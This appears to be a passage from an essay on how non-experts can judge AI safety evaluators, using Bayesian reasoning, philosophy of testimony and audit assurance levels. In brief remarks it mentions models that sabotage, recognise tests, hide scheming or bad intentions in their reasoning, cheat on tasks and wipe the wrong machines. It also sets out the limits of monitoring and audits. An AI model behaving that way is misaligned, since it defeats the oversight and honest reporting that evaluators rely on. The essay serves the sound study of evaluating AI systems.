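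How much a novice can get from an argument depends on whether its statements are *esoteric* or *exoteric*. An esoteric statement belongs to the expert's subject, and the novice cannot tell from her own knowledge whether it is true. An exoteric statement is one she can assess. For the civil servant, the claim that Sol's abilities fit the long-term trend is esoteric. The claim that METR published three different time horizons for Sol is exoteric, since she can open the report and count them.

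A novice can't assess most of the premises in an expert's argument, or how well they support the conclusion, so following the argument can seldom justify the novice in believing it. Goldman thinks the novice may still learn something from how the experts argue. If one expert rebuts every point her rival makes, and the rival never answers her points, she probably knows more. Goldman treats quick and fluent replies as a much weaker sign, because a coached witness can produce them too.

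Grundmann gives little weight even to rebuttals. A quack may debate as well as an expert or better, and telling good rebuttals from bad ones takes knowledge that laypeople generally lack. He adds that people often find true scientific theories completely counterintuitive. This seems right about public debates, but a reader can at least see whether an evaluator has answered its critics. If it ignores a serious published criticism for a year, she has a reason to doubt the evaluator, even if she can't judge the criticism.

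Agreement among experts helps only if they did not just copy one another. Readers can also consider appraisals of the experts, which include degrees, professional accreditation and the opinions of others in the field. Grundmann advises starting with the people whom science has selected as its members and then following the consensus among them, provided that science is working properly, with open competition and no excluded viewpoints. AI evaluation only partly meets this condition, since a developer chooses who may test a model before release, and a critic who would have tested it differently may never get the chance.

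An evaluator's interests are often among the easiest things for a novice to discover. The civil servant doesn't need to understand the tests to find out who paid for an evaluation and who could veto its conclusions. But Goldman suspects that a track record may be the best evidence.

### Forecasts that anyone can check later

A novice who cannot judge statements in an expert's field seems unable to check the expert's track record, since she would have to know which of the expert's past statements were right.

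Goldman answers that a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. His example is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000, only people with special knowledge could assess it, but on the day, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check it by looking up. If a forecaster is repeatedly right about such things, a novice can infer that the forecaster has a method the novice lacks, without knowing what it is. The inference is stronger when there were many possible answers. For example, a doctor who picks the one medicine that works out of thousands is unlikely to have guessed. Once novices have identified a few experts this way, they also have some reason to trust the people those experts train or recommend.

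Grundmann thinks this method is of limited use. Many fields make few predictions, and when scientists do make them, they often confirm them in laboratories, with results an outsider couldn't interpret. Outsiders can check AI evaluators more easily than historians or philosophers, because companies release many of the models that evaluators test, and millions of people then use them. Three cases show how much a reader can learn from what happens after release.

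The group that later became METR tested early versions of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, the group found that the model was ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown without human help. Very few people could have assessed that finding on the day of release. By April, hobbyists were running programs such as Auto-GPT, which let GPT-4 set its own tasks and try to carry them out, and anyone watching could see it lose track of its goal or repeat the same steps. The finding held up, although the group had not tested the final version.

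On 20 December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on abstract visual puzzles, announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% within the test's cost limit and 87.5% with far more computing power. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. The foundation tested the public version that month and got 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at the medium one. OpenAI confirmed that this was not the model the foundation had tested in December. Both sets of scores may have been accurate, but a buyer who relied on the December scores would have been wrong about the product. A safety finding could mislead in the same way if the released model differs from the one tested.

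The third case is from March 2025, when METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model at the time, released that February, had a time horizon of about an hour. On that trend, the leading models would reach about 5.4 hours (2^(17/7)) seventeen months later, in July 2026. Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours by METR's usual way of counting. METR had noted in 2025 that progress might have sped up recently, and a doubling every four months would have implied about 19 hours. METR was right to expect fast growth, but its main estimate of the rate was too low.

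The third case is less like an eclipse than it first appears, because METR both made the forecast and took the later measurement, which it called unreliable. The public can only see something cruder, such as whether AI agents now finish jobs that earlier ones could not.

Three cases are too few to establish a track record, and none of them involves the judgement that a relying party probably cares about most, that a catastrophe is unlikely. Such judgements are hard to check even afterwards. If an evaluator puts the chance of a catastrophe within a year at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 50, there is still a 98% chance that none will occur that year. Evaluators could build more useful records by also publishing forecasts about common events, such as how often users will catch a model deleting files without permission in its first three months.

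### Who can check what

Most citizens will hear of an evaluation through the news, and they should not assume that a journalist has checked it. *How to think about journalism in a world of experts* (Time, 2025) cites research suggesting that reporters tend to rely on their sources, often without verifying anything, unless something contradicts them. It also quotes the media scholar Matt Carlson, who says that a quotation leaves the burden of proof with the source. Ten news stories about one evaluation may therefore contain no check at all. A citizen with an hour to spare does better to read the evaluator's own report. She cannot check the measurements, but she can see which model the evaluator tested and when, whether it reported a measurement or a judgement about risk, and whether the developer could block anything.

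A company that wants to buy an AI system can do all this and also try the system on its own work. A hospital might give it 300 old cases and have doctors review the answers. If they find no serious errors, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the rate of serious errors on similar cases is below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce at least one in 300 cases about 95% of the time. Outside evaluators probably haven't tested the system on that hospital's records. But the trial would reveal little about a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity for sabotage. The hospital should also ask the seller to state in writing whether the version on sale is the one the evaluators tested.

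Independent researchers can examine the test. They may find that the scoring program accepts wrong answers, or that the questions were online when the developer trained the model. After the model is released, they can rerun the test if the evaluator has published it, though evaluators keep some questions secret so that developers cannot train models on them. Researchers usually do not have the raw chain of thought that some evaluators saw before release.

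A regulator with the legal power can demand the unpublished logs, question staff and send in its own testers. Its difficulty is more likely to be a shortage of people who can understand what they find. If it hires consultants, it has to decide whether to trust them, which is the civil servant's problem again. Once the regulator announces its conclusion, everyone else has to decide how far to trust that too.

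### What spot checks can find

Someone who cannot check a whole report can check a sample of it. Suppose a careless evaluator has made mistakes in 20% of its claims, and a reader picks ten claims at random. Each has an 80% chance of being correct, so the chance that all ten are correct is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or 0.8¹⁰, which is about 11%. The reader will catch at least one mistake about 89% of the time. (This treats the report as very long. If it contains only 50 claims, ten of them wrong, she will miss them all about 8% of the time.)

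Small samples are much worse at detecting less careless work. The table gives the chance of finding no mistake at all.

| Share of claims that are wrong | 10 checks | 30 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

So ten clean checks are decent evidence that a report is not riddled with mistakes, and very weak evidence that it contains none.

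The calculation holds only if the reader recognises every mistake she looks at and chooses the claims at random. If she notices only half of those mistakes, her chance of finding none in the original example rises from 11% to 35%. Nor is her choice random in practice, because she can check only claims that outsiders can verify, such as dates, sums, quotations and the names of model versions. Accuracy in these is some evidence of care elsewhere, but the evaluator may still have misjudged the risk.

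Some mistakes also matter far more than others. If 49 of a report's 50 claims are true and the false one is that the evaluator tested the version now on sale, ten random checks will miss the false claim 80% of the time. After a few random checks, the reader should therefore check the claims on which the conclusion depends. Random checks are still useful because an evaluator that cannot predict which claims people will check has a reason to take care over all of them.

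### Checking by computation

Someone relying on an evaluator's report can check some of its claims by computation, and so needs to trust the evaluator less. The simplest way is to repeat the test on a model whose *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves, are public. She can confirm that she has the same file as the evaluator by comparing *hashes*, short codes computed from each file that differ if the files differ.

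Even an honest repeat of a test can give a different result, because models answer partly at random. If a model succeeds 60% of the time, ten attempts will produce seven or more successes 38% of the time and five or fewer 37% of the time. Two teams could therefore report 7 out of 10 and 5 out of 10 without either making a mistake. They would need many more attempts to find out whether the difference was due to chance.

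A test is harder to repeat when the developer keeps the weights secret and the evaluator keeps the questions secret. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running such tests inside a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look into or alter. The hardware first signs a statement identifying the software running there. Once both parties have checked this statement, the developer sends in the encrypted model and the evaluator sends in the encrypted test, and neither sees what the other sent. The software runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, together with hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. When a member of the public later uses the model in another sealed environment, the software there compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ.

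Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, using 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. They had to compress the model to make it fit, and it answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on ordinary hardware. They attribute the gap partly to the compression, so a compressed model's score may be a poor estimate of the original's.

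The method was also slow and expensive. The paper gives the method's cost as 21.7 times that of running the model on a graphics processor, but the prices it lists, $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), differ by a factor of about 48. The figure of 21.7 fits a comparison between a graphics processor and an ordinary processor without the sealed environment. A reader can find this mistake with simple arithmetic, and it does not affect whether the method works. The researchers expect newer hardware to reduce the extra cost to perhaps five times.

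Someone who relies on such a result no longer has to trust the auditor to report the score honestly, but she does have to trust the maker of the hardware, which was Amazon in this case. Security researchers have found ways to attack several systems of this kind. Running the test on hardware from several makers would let her choose which maker to trust, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then expose the model or the test questions.

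Cryptographers are working on proofs that do not depend on special hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes one such proof system, FlashProve. The provider publishes a fingerprint of its model's weights, then attaches to each answer a mathematical proof that those weights produced it. The proof reveals nothing about the weights. If OpenAI had used such a system for o3, anyone could have seen that the model on sale in April 2025 was not the one the ARC Prize Foundation had tested in December, but not whether the difference mattered.

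Until recently this was impractical. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best proofs of this type as thousands of times slower than running the model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times the normal computing time for a model with 400 billion weights. An ordinary processor can check a proof in about 17 seconds. At the reported speed of 110 tokens a second, one graphics processor would take about 78 minutes to prove 500 answers of 1,024 tokens each. That is practical for many tests but not for every answer a company sells. Customers could instead demand proofs for a few past answers chosen at random. If a provider had secretly used a cheaper model for 20% of its answers, ten random proof demands would expose it about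 89% of the time, by the same arithmetic as before.

*Sable* (2026) presents a rival proof system that suits auditors of models with public weights, but its proofs would reveal a secret model's weights after about 20,000 uses. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, points out that customers also cannot verify the hidden instructions a provider adds to their requests, or how much reasoning it lets the model do. Either can change how a model behaves while its weights stay the same. Song's system is meant to make both verifiable.

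Few relying parties could judge whether any of these systems is sound. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to help build FlashProve. Because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team wrote the main security guarantees as proofs that a computer can check, and published the code. A cryptographer can examine all this, but the civil servant would have to trust the cryptographer's judgment.

She would also still have to ask whether the test was any good. Sealed hardware and cryptographic proofs can show that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, but not that a model with that score is safe, or that it will behave the same way when it does not detect that it is being tested. If an auditor tested a model only by asking whether it intended any harm, and it answered "no", the hardware would certify the result and FlashProve could prove that the answer came from the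 right model, even though the answer would be weak evidence of safety.

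## How far should a favourable report raise your confidence, and how much is enough?

Suppose a hospital wants to buy an AI system that drafts drug orders. Its managers think there is a 20% chance that the system has a serious flaw, because about one in five similar products turned out to have one. An outside evaluator then passes the system. The managers know from the evaluator's record that it passes 95% of sound systems and 30% of flawed ones. (The numbers are imaginary.)

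Out of 1,000 such systems, 800 would be sound and 200 flawed. The evaluator would pass 760 of the sound ones and 60 of the flawed ones, so 60 of the 820 systems that passed would be flawed. The pass should therefore lower the managers' estimate of the chance that their system is flawed from 20% to about 7.3%.

This is an instance of *Bayes' rule*, which relates what a person believed before learning something to what she should believe afterwards. The rule is simplest when stated in odds:

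odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the report if the system is safe, divided by its probability if the system is not. For a pass, that is 0.95 divided by 0.30, or about 3.2. The odds that the system is safe start at 4 to 1 (80% against 20%), and the pass raises them to about 12.7 to 1, which leaves a 7.3% chance of a flaw. A report with a likelihood ratio of 1 would not change the odds. If the evaluator had failed the system, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.05 divided by 0.70, or 1/14, and the chance of a flaw would have risen to 78%.

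The managers have to supply their own starting estimate of the chance of a flaw. The same pass would have lowered an estimate of 5% to 1.6%, and an estimate of 50% to 24%. Two careful readers who agree about how good an evaluator is can therefore still disagree about how likely the system it passed is to have a flaw.

Reductionists can use this arithmetic to say what a hearer's positive reasons must establish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several of them have answered their critics with Bayesian accounts of how a hearer could get such reasons. On these accounts, the managers need grounds for thinking that the evaluator passes sound systems more often than flawed ones. A non-reductionist lets them presume something like this until they learn otherwise. But if they only presume that the evaluator is trustworthy, they can't tell from that presumption alone whether the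 likelihood ratio is 3 or 300.

### How often do flawed systems pass?

The table shows what happens to the managers' 20% when the evaluator's two pass rates change.

| Sound systems that pass | Flawed systems that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Chance of a flaw after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30% | 3.2 | 7.3% |
| 100% | 30% | 3.3 | 7.0% |
| 80% | 30% | 2.7 | 8.6% |
| 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 13.6% |
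| 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 2.6% |
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 0.3% |

The pass rate for flawed systems matters much more than the pass rate for sound ones. Halving the pass rate for flawed systems doubles the likelihood ratio, while an evaluator that never failed a sound system would only improve the result from 7.3% to 7.0%.

Evaluators of AI systems seldom state this second rate, because to measure it they would need a collection of systems that they knew to be flawed. Forensic scientists can create the equivalent by making fingerprints in the laboratory. They know which finger left each print, so they can count how often an examiner matches one to the wrong person.

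Lund and Iyer (2024), in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations*, show how much such counts can help a layperson. Their imaginary juror, Alice, hears a fingerprint examiner, Bert, declare a match. She assumes he has some skill but doesn't know how much, which justifies a likelihood ratio of only 4. Then she sees results from a large study in which examiners declared a match in 61.4% of 5,969 comparisons of prints from the same finger, and in only 6 of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers. Her likelihood ratio rises to 358. Bert's explanation of his methods would have helped her little because she cannot judge them, but she can understand a count of his profession's mistakes.

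Lund and Iyer treat validation as a matter of degree, and they object to the common habit of asking whether a method "has been validated". Alice's likelihood ratio for a declared match would still be rising after 5,000 comparisons, with no point at which the method becomes validated. They also warn against letting the expert choose the likelihood ratio. Bert can report his own, but Alice has to decide how likely he would have been to report it if the prints did not match.

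Counts like these can change the apparent meaning of a verdict. In a study that Lund and Iyer cite, firearms examiners called a comparison of cartridge cases "inconclusive" about 1% of the time when the same gun had fired both, and about 34% of the time when different guns had. The verdict was about 33 times as common when the guns were different, though a juror would naturally take it to favour neither side. An AI evaluator's refusal to give a verdict might be just as informative. Outsiders cannot tell what Apollo Research's refusal to assess Claude Opus 4.6 suggests about the model without knowing how often Apollo declines, and for which kinds of model.

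An AI evaluator could estimate how often it passes flawed systems by having someone build flaws into some copies of a system, then testing all the copies without knowing which ones have flaws. It would need many flawed copies. An evaluator that caught ten planted flaws out of ten might still pass as many as 26% of flawed systems, because at that rate it would catch all ten about 5% of the time. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones.

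A single miss rate can also hide large differences between kinds of flaw. Suppose two thirds of flawed systems have obvious flaws, which the evaluator misses 5% of the time, and one third have subtle flaws, which it misses 80% of the time. Its overall miss rate is still 30%, but of the 60 flawed systems it passes, about 53 have subtle flaws. So if the hospital buys a flawed system, the flaw will probably be one this evaluator is bad at finding, and the managers would learn little by asking the evaluator to repeat the same tests.

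### Error and insincerity

A flawed system can pass because the evaluator missed the flaw, or because the evaluator found it and kept quiet. The 30% figure covers both. Suppose the evaluator's tests miss 20% of flawed systems, and it conceals one in eight of the flaws it finds. Of 200 flawed systems, it misses 40, finds 160 and conceals 20, which again makes 60 passes. If it reported every flaw it found, the chance of a flaw after a pass would fall from 7.3% to 5.0%. If its tests were perfect but it still concealed one flaw in eight, the chance would fall to 3.2%.

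With different numbers, the evaluator's honesty could matter more than its skill, and someone who knows only the total chance of a misleading report can't tell which to worry about. The two problems need largely different remedies, because better tests don't stop an evaluator from concealing a flaw, and an honest evaluator can still miss one, for instance because the model recognised the test.

People seem to judge a witness's trustworthiness separately from the witness's access to accurate information. Lagnado reports two studies of a Bayesian model that treats these as separate quantities. Participants read testimony in a legal case and rated how likely the defendant was to be guilty. The model accounted for about 87% of the variation in their ratings in the first study and 70% in the second.

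Some failures do not fit neatly under either heading. Goldman points out that an interest can distort an expert's opinion even when the expert is sincere. An evaluator might find an alarming result, want it to be a fluke, and sincerely come to believe that it was. The hospital then gets the same unjustified pass as if the evaluator had lied, but questions about the evaluator's honesty would not have exposed the problem.

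### "We found no danger"

Suppose the managers are worried about a flaw that makes the system order a dangerous dose in 1% of cases. The evaluator tries 50 cases and truthfully reports that it found no dangerous doses. A system with the flaw would pass all 50 cases about 61% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.7, and the chance of a flaw falls from 20% to 13%. After 300 clean cases, the ratio would be about 20, and the chance of a flaw would be 1.2%.

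The evaluator could write the same sentence after one trial, 50 trials or 300. If the managers see only the sentence, and think 50 trials and 300 trials equally likely, they should put the chance of a flaw at 7.6%. An evaluator that ran 300 trials but didn't report the number has made its work much less useful.

Toxicologists argued for a long time about a result of this kind. In 1978 Richard Kociba and colleagues at Dow Chemical published a study in which they gave female rats dioxin for two years, with 50 at each dose. Rats on the lowest dose had no significant excess of liver tumours, which some scientists took as a sign that dioxin is harmless below a certain dose. The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, notes that a study with 50 rats per group could not have detected a dose that gave cancer to an extra 1% of them. The lowest dose might have looked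 safe only because the study was too small to detect the harm.

"We found evidence of safety" is a stronger claim, if the evaluator means it, because it implies an observation that would have been unlikely if the system were dangerous. The evaluator might have planted dosing errors in copies of the system and confirmed that its tests caught nearly all of them. Or it might have found that a separate program blocks every order above a fixed dose. Apollo made this stronger kind of claim when it judged that GPT-5.2 probably could not cause a catastrophe by scheming. A model that cannot cause such harm is safe in that respect whatever its aims. Seeing no sign of scheming would have been weaker evidence, because the model might have been hiding it.

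### Bad news from a friend

A friendlier evaluator, which wants the developer's products to succeed, might pass 99% of sound systems and 70% of flawed ones. If it passes the hospital's system, the chance of a flaw falls only from 20% to 15%. If it fails the system, the chance rises to 88%, compared with 78% after a fail from the original evaluator. Its fail is stronger evidence of a flaw because it fails only 1% of sound systems.

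Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may sponsor studies mainly of drugs that already look promising, which could explain part of the gap without bias. But if bias explains any of it, an unfavourable conclusion in a company's own study deserves particular attention.

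For the same reason, OpenAI's admission that GPT-5.6 Sol wiped the wrong virtual machines is more convincing than a reassuring statement from OpenAI would be. This applies only to admissions that go against the speaker's interests. An evaluator that wanted to look candid could criticise a few trivial faults in every system it passed, and readers could not then use its criticisms to tell which systems were flawed.

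### The decision threshold

The managers still have to decide whether 7.3% is low enough. Let *B* be the benefit of relying on a sound system and *L* the loss from relying on a flawed one, both measured against not using the system at all. If *p* is the chance of a flaw, relying on the system is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* on average. This is positive when (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pL*, which simplifies to:

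*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, reasons the same way about a man deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake. The man thinks the odds are 4 to 1 that the ice will hold. If a soaking would be as bad as an afternoon's skating would be good, the threshold for his confidence in the ice is 50%, so he should skate despite a 20% chance of falling in.

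Drug orders carry higher stakes. Suppose a pharmacist at the hospital checks every order before anyone gives the drug, so a flawed system would mostly waste time and only occasionally hurt a patient. If the loss is ten times the benefit, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9.1%. The chance of a flaw after the pass is 7.3%, so the hospital should use the system. A second hospital plans to send the orders straight to the pumps that deliver the drugs. Its loss would be a hundred times the benefit, so its threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. With the same report and the same 7.3% chance of a flaw, it should not use the system.

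The report can change the decision only if the loss is between four and about 12.7 times the benefit. Below that range, a 20% chance of a flaw would already have been acceptable, and the hospital could have bought the system without waiting for a pass. Above it, even a pass would not be enough. To satisfy the second hospital, the evaluator would have to pass fewer than 3.8% of flawed systems. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 78 planted flaws without a single miss. The second hospital would probably find it cheaper to hire a pharmacist, which would reduce the loss rather than the uncertainty.

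The formula assumes that the managers can measure a benefit to the hospital and an injury to a patient on one scale, and that they have a defensible starting figure for the chance of a flaw. For people who lack such a figure, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the policy whose worst expected loss is smallest, counting a missed benefit as a loss. The first hospital would lose at most *B* by never using the system. A policy of using it only after a pass has an expected loss of 3*B* if the system is flawed, because flawed systems pass 30% of the time and the loss is then 10*B*. Under Wald's rule, the hospital would therefore not use the system, whatever the evaluator's verdict.

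Jeffrey calls Wald's rule "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism", because anyone who follows it behaves as if nature were trying to hurt them. He concedes that people sometimes do well to be this cautious, but he has no account of when. Such an account would matter for the risk of an AI catastrophe, where a starting figure is much harder to defend than for hospital software.

### Whose threshold is in the verdict?

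An evaluator that writes "pass" has decided that its evidence is good enough, but the same evidence may be enough for one hospital and not for another.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that scientists cannot avoid decisions of this kind. A scientist's job includes accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and since evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, she has to decide when the evidence is strong enough. That depends on how bad a mistake would be. She should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner concludes that making moral judgements is part of her work as a scientist. The philosopher Carl Hempel later named the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

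Isaac Levi replied that accepting a hypothesis is different from acting on it. Robert Audi thought Rudner's argument was the most plausible yet for its conclusion, and judged it partly by that distinction. Jeffrey went further and denied that scientists should accept hypotheses at all. In his example, a batch of polio vaccine may contain live virus, and a doctor is deciding whether to give it to a child while a vet is deciding whether to give it to a monkey. No single verdict can suit them both, so the scientist should give them the probability that the vaccine is safe and let them decide. An evaluator that followed this advice would give both hospitals its pass rates and let each apply its own threshold.

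Rudner had anticipated this answer. He argued that reporting a probability of 7.3% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 7.3%, so the scientist still has to make a moral judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He seems right that a person can have a certain degree of confidence without first accepting a theory about it. But someone at the evaluator still has to decide when to stop checking the figure and publish it, and she should surely check for longer if patients could die. Jeffrey also admits that scientists as he describes them would look unfamiliar. Physics textbooks, for example, state Maxwell's equations as laws, with no probability attached.

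Douglas raises the more practical difficulty that values also affect the data used to calculate a probability. Pathologists examined the liver slides from the Dow study three times between 1978 and 1990, and reported different numbers of tumours each time. The last time, seven experts disagreed about how to classify some of the slides and decided by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will tend to make dioxin look safer than it is, while calling them all cancerous will tend to make it look more dangerous. Either policy affects how strictly a regulator controls the chemical, but the regulator can't see from the totals how the borderline growths were classified.

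AI evaluators face borderline cases too. METR, for example, had to decide how to count the tasks on which Sol cheated. It published a figure for each way of counting, which largely meets Douglas's concern because readers could see the choice and make it differently. But an evaluator can't do this for every small decision in a long project, and it may not notice that it is making some of them.

It also has to decide how strict the evaluation should be. Suppose the hospital's evaluator kept the same tests but applied a stricter standard, passing 80% of sound systems and 10% of flawed ones. The chance that a passed system was flawed would drop to 3.0%, but for every 1,000 systems tested, the evaluator would reject 160 sound ones instead of 40. Only a better test could reduce both kinds of mistake. As Rudner argued, whether the stricter standard is an improvement depends on how much harm the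 flawed systems would do and how much good the rejected sound ones would have done.

Douglas argues that values may help decide how much evidence to demand but may not count as evidence themselves. An evaluator may ask for more tests because patients could die, but it may not conclude that a system is sound on the grounds that a sound system would save lives.

### Can stakes change what you may believe?

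Although both hospitals have the same report and the same 7.3%, they should clearly act differently. Philosophers disagree about whether they may also believe different things.

Fantl and McGrath (2002), in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification*, think that the stakes may affect whether you know something. They imagine that you are about to take a train from Boston to Providence, and a stranger mentions that it stops at Foxboro, which he heard when he bought his ticket. If you hardly care where the train stops, his word seems good enough for you to know. But if your career depends on reaching Foxboro on time, it seems that you do not know and ought to check, even though your evidence is the same.

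Fantl and McGrath admit that these reactions alone prove little, so they offer an argument. Suppose the second hospital's managers know that the system is sound. They also know that if it is sound, using it is the best thing they can do. Then they know that using it is best, so it is rational for them to use it. But it is not rational for them to use it, so they do not know that it is sound. Fantl and McGrath extend this argument from knowledge to justification, by which they mean having evidence good enough for knowledge. They conclude that you are justified in believing something only if it is rational for you to act as if it were true.

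The first hospital meets this condition, which is necessary but not sufficient for its managers to be justified. Confidence of 92.7% may also be too low for knowledge. A lottery ticket holder can be far more confident of losing, yet many philosophers deny that she knows she will lose.

Jason Stanley defended a similar view in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005). In his best-known example, Hannah remembers that her bank was open on a recent Saturday, and wonders whether she can leave a deposit until tomorrow. Stanley thinks she knows that the bank will be open if nothing depends on it, but not if she has to cover an important bill, even one she has forgotten about. On his view, a manager who had no idea that the drug orders went straight to the pumps would not know that the system was sound, and would have no way of noticing that they didn't know.

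Weatherson (2024), in *Evidence*, goes further and argues that even a person's evidence can depend on what is at stake. Parveen sees an old friend, Rahul, across a restaurant in poor light. Ordinarily, his presence would be part of her evidence. Then she plays a game in which she picks either "Two plus two equals four" or "Rahul is in the restaurant" and wins a prize if she correctly judges whether that sentence is true. She should obviously pick the sum, which would be hard to explain if Rahul's presence were still part of her evidence. If Weatherson is right, stakes could affect the Bayesian calculation as well as the threshold. The first hospital might take as given that the evaluator ran 300 trials, while the second could take as given only that the evaluator claimed to have run them.

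Critics accept the advice about what to do but reject the conclusion about belief. Richard Foley distinguishes *epistemically rational* belief, which aims only at truth, from *responsible* belief, which takes account of a person's other goals and limited time. In his view, the managers of both hospitals are equally rational in the first sense, but at the second hospital it would be irresponsible not to investigate further. Keith Lehrer suggests that when much depends on a claim, people may know it and still be wrong to say "I know", because others would take this as a guarantee.

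The disagreement is about whether someone who knows something may ignore the chance of being wrong about it. Fantl and McGrath find it incoherent to say "I know the system is sound, but I had better not use it". A critic can answer that careful people often hold off acting on what they know. A surgeon who knows which kidney is diseased still checks the chart again before operating. The critic's view also avoids an awkward result of Fantl and McGrath's account, on which the second hospital could become justified in believing that the system is sound merely by hiring a pharmacist who had learned nothing about it.

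Fantl and McGrath accept that if an error would be infinitely bad, only complete certainty would be enough. The same is approximately true for very large finite losses, since the threshold *B*/(*B* + *L*) approaches zero as *L* grows. If the loss is a catastrophe that kills millions of people, probably no evaluator's word could justify a government in believing outright that a system is safe. On Foley's view, the government might still rationally believe that the system is safe while preparing for the possibility that it isn't.

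On either view, one reader can't safely adopt another's conclusion. If a manager at the first hospital tells a colleague at the second that the system is sound, she may be sincere, and reasonable by her own hospital's standards. The colleague still needs to ask how likely a flaw is, because a system with a 7.3% chance of one might count as "sound" by those standards.

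## Was the evaluator in a position to know?

In Goldman's example, a blindfolded man describes passing cars. The problem with his report is that he cannot see the cars, though he may be honest and may believe what he says.

Goldman compares a layperson judging an expert to a juror judging an eyewitness. Without knowing who committed the crime, the juror can find out whether the witness was at the scene and how good the witness's eyesight is. Learning which model an AI evaluator tested, for how long, and what the company let the evaluator see is like learning whether the witness was at the scene. The evaluator's competence, which corresponds to eyesight, is harder to check.

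Goldman holds that an expert must know a substantial body of truths about a subject, not just more than most people do. Avoiding a few common mistakes is not enough. Even the world's best forecasters of AI catastrophe could fall short if nobody yet knows much about the subject.

### What an evaluator needs to see

An evaluator needs to test the right model, and a company rarely has only one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers run research models, partner previews, versions adapted for single customers, and internal tools with more permissions than the public product. If an evaluator correctly finds that the public product is low-risk, readers may wrongly conclude that the whole company is. The paper calls this mistake of treating a part as the whole an *abstraction error*. A reader can make the same error about a single model if the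 company has given it a new tool or loosened a filter since the evaluation.

Evaluators also differ in how much of a model they can examine. With *black-box* access, an evaluator can only send requests and read the responses. With *white-box* access, it can also study the model's weights and its internal activity as it runs. *Grey-box* access lies in between. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises, asks companies to give outside evaluators adequate access. Its examples include access to the model's internal activity, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safety measures. Access to that version matters because an evaluator who sees only refusals learns how well the safeguards work, but little about what the model could do for someone who got past them.

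The evaluator also needs to know what the company rewarded or penalised in training. If the company penalised the model for writing down bad intentions, a clean chain of thought may show only that the model learned not to write them down, and the evaluator cannot tell this from the text. The evaluator needs to talk to staff too, because they know whether the company follows its written procedures, and it needs enough time to ask follow-up questions.

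### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four *AI Assurance Levels* by how confident an auditor can be in its conclusion, whatever the conclusion is. For example, an auditor could find with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor still takes on trust | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
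| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company says | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | That the records it samples are typical, and that the company is not actively deceiving it | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | That the monitoring equipment works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | That nobody has found a wholly new way to evade checks or break well-studied cryptography | Perhaps late 2027 |

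At level 1, a small team examines one system, with access to several versions of the model, chains of thought and a few internal documents. The team can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork, but it would miss deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues guess that such an audit costs between $300,000 and $600,000.

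They call this level the peak of current practice because most evaluators had much less. At the end of 2025 the typical evaluator used the same product as any customer, under a confidential contract, and tested a model once without looking at how the company was run. Only a few projects had reached level 1. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report among the first. (Three of the paper's many authors work at METR, so this is not quite an outsider's classification.)

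An auditor at level 2 repeats some of the company's own tests, interviews staff in several departments, and confirms that the model it examined is the one the public is getting. This should expose sloppiness and selective reporting. A company determined to hide a training run could probably still do so, since the auditor sees only samples.

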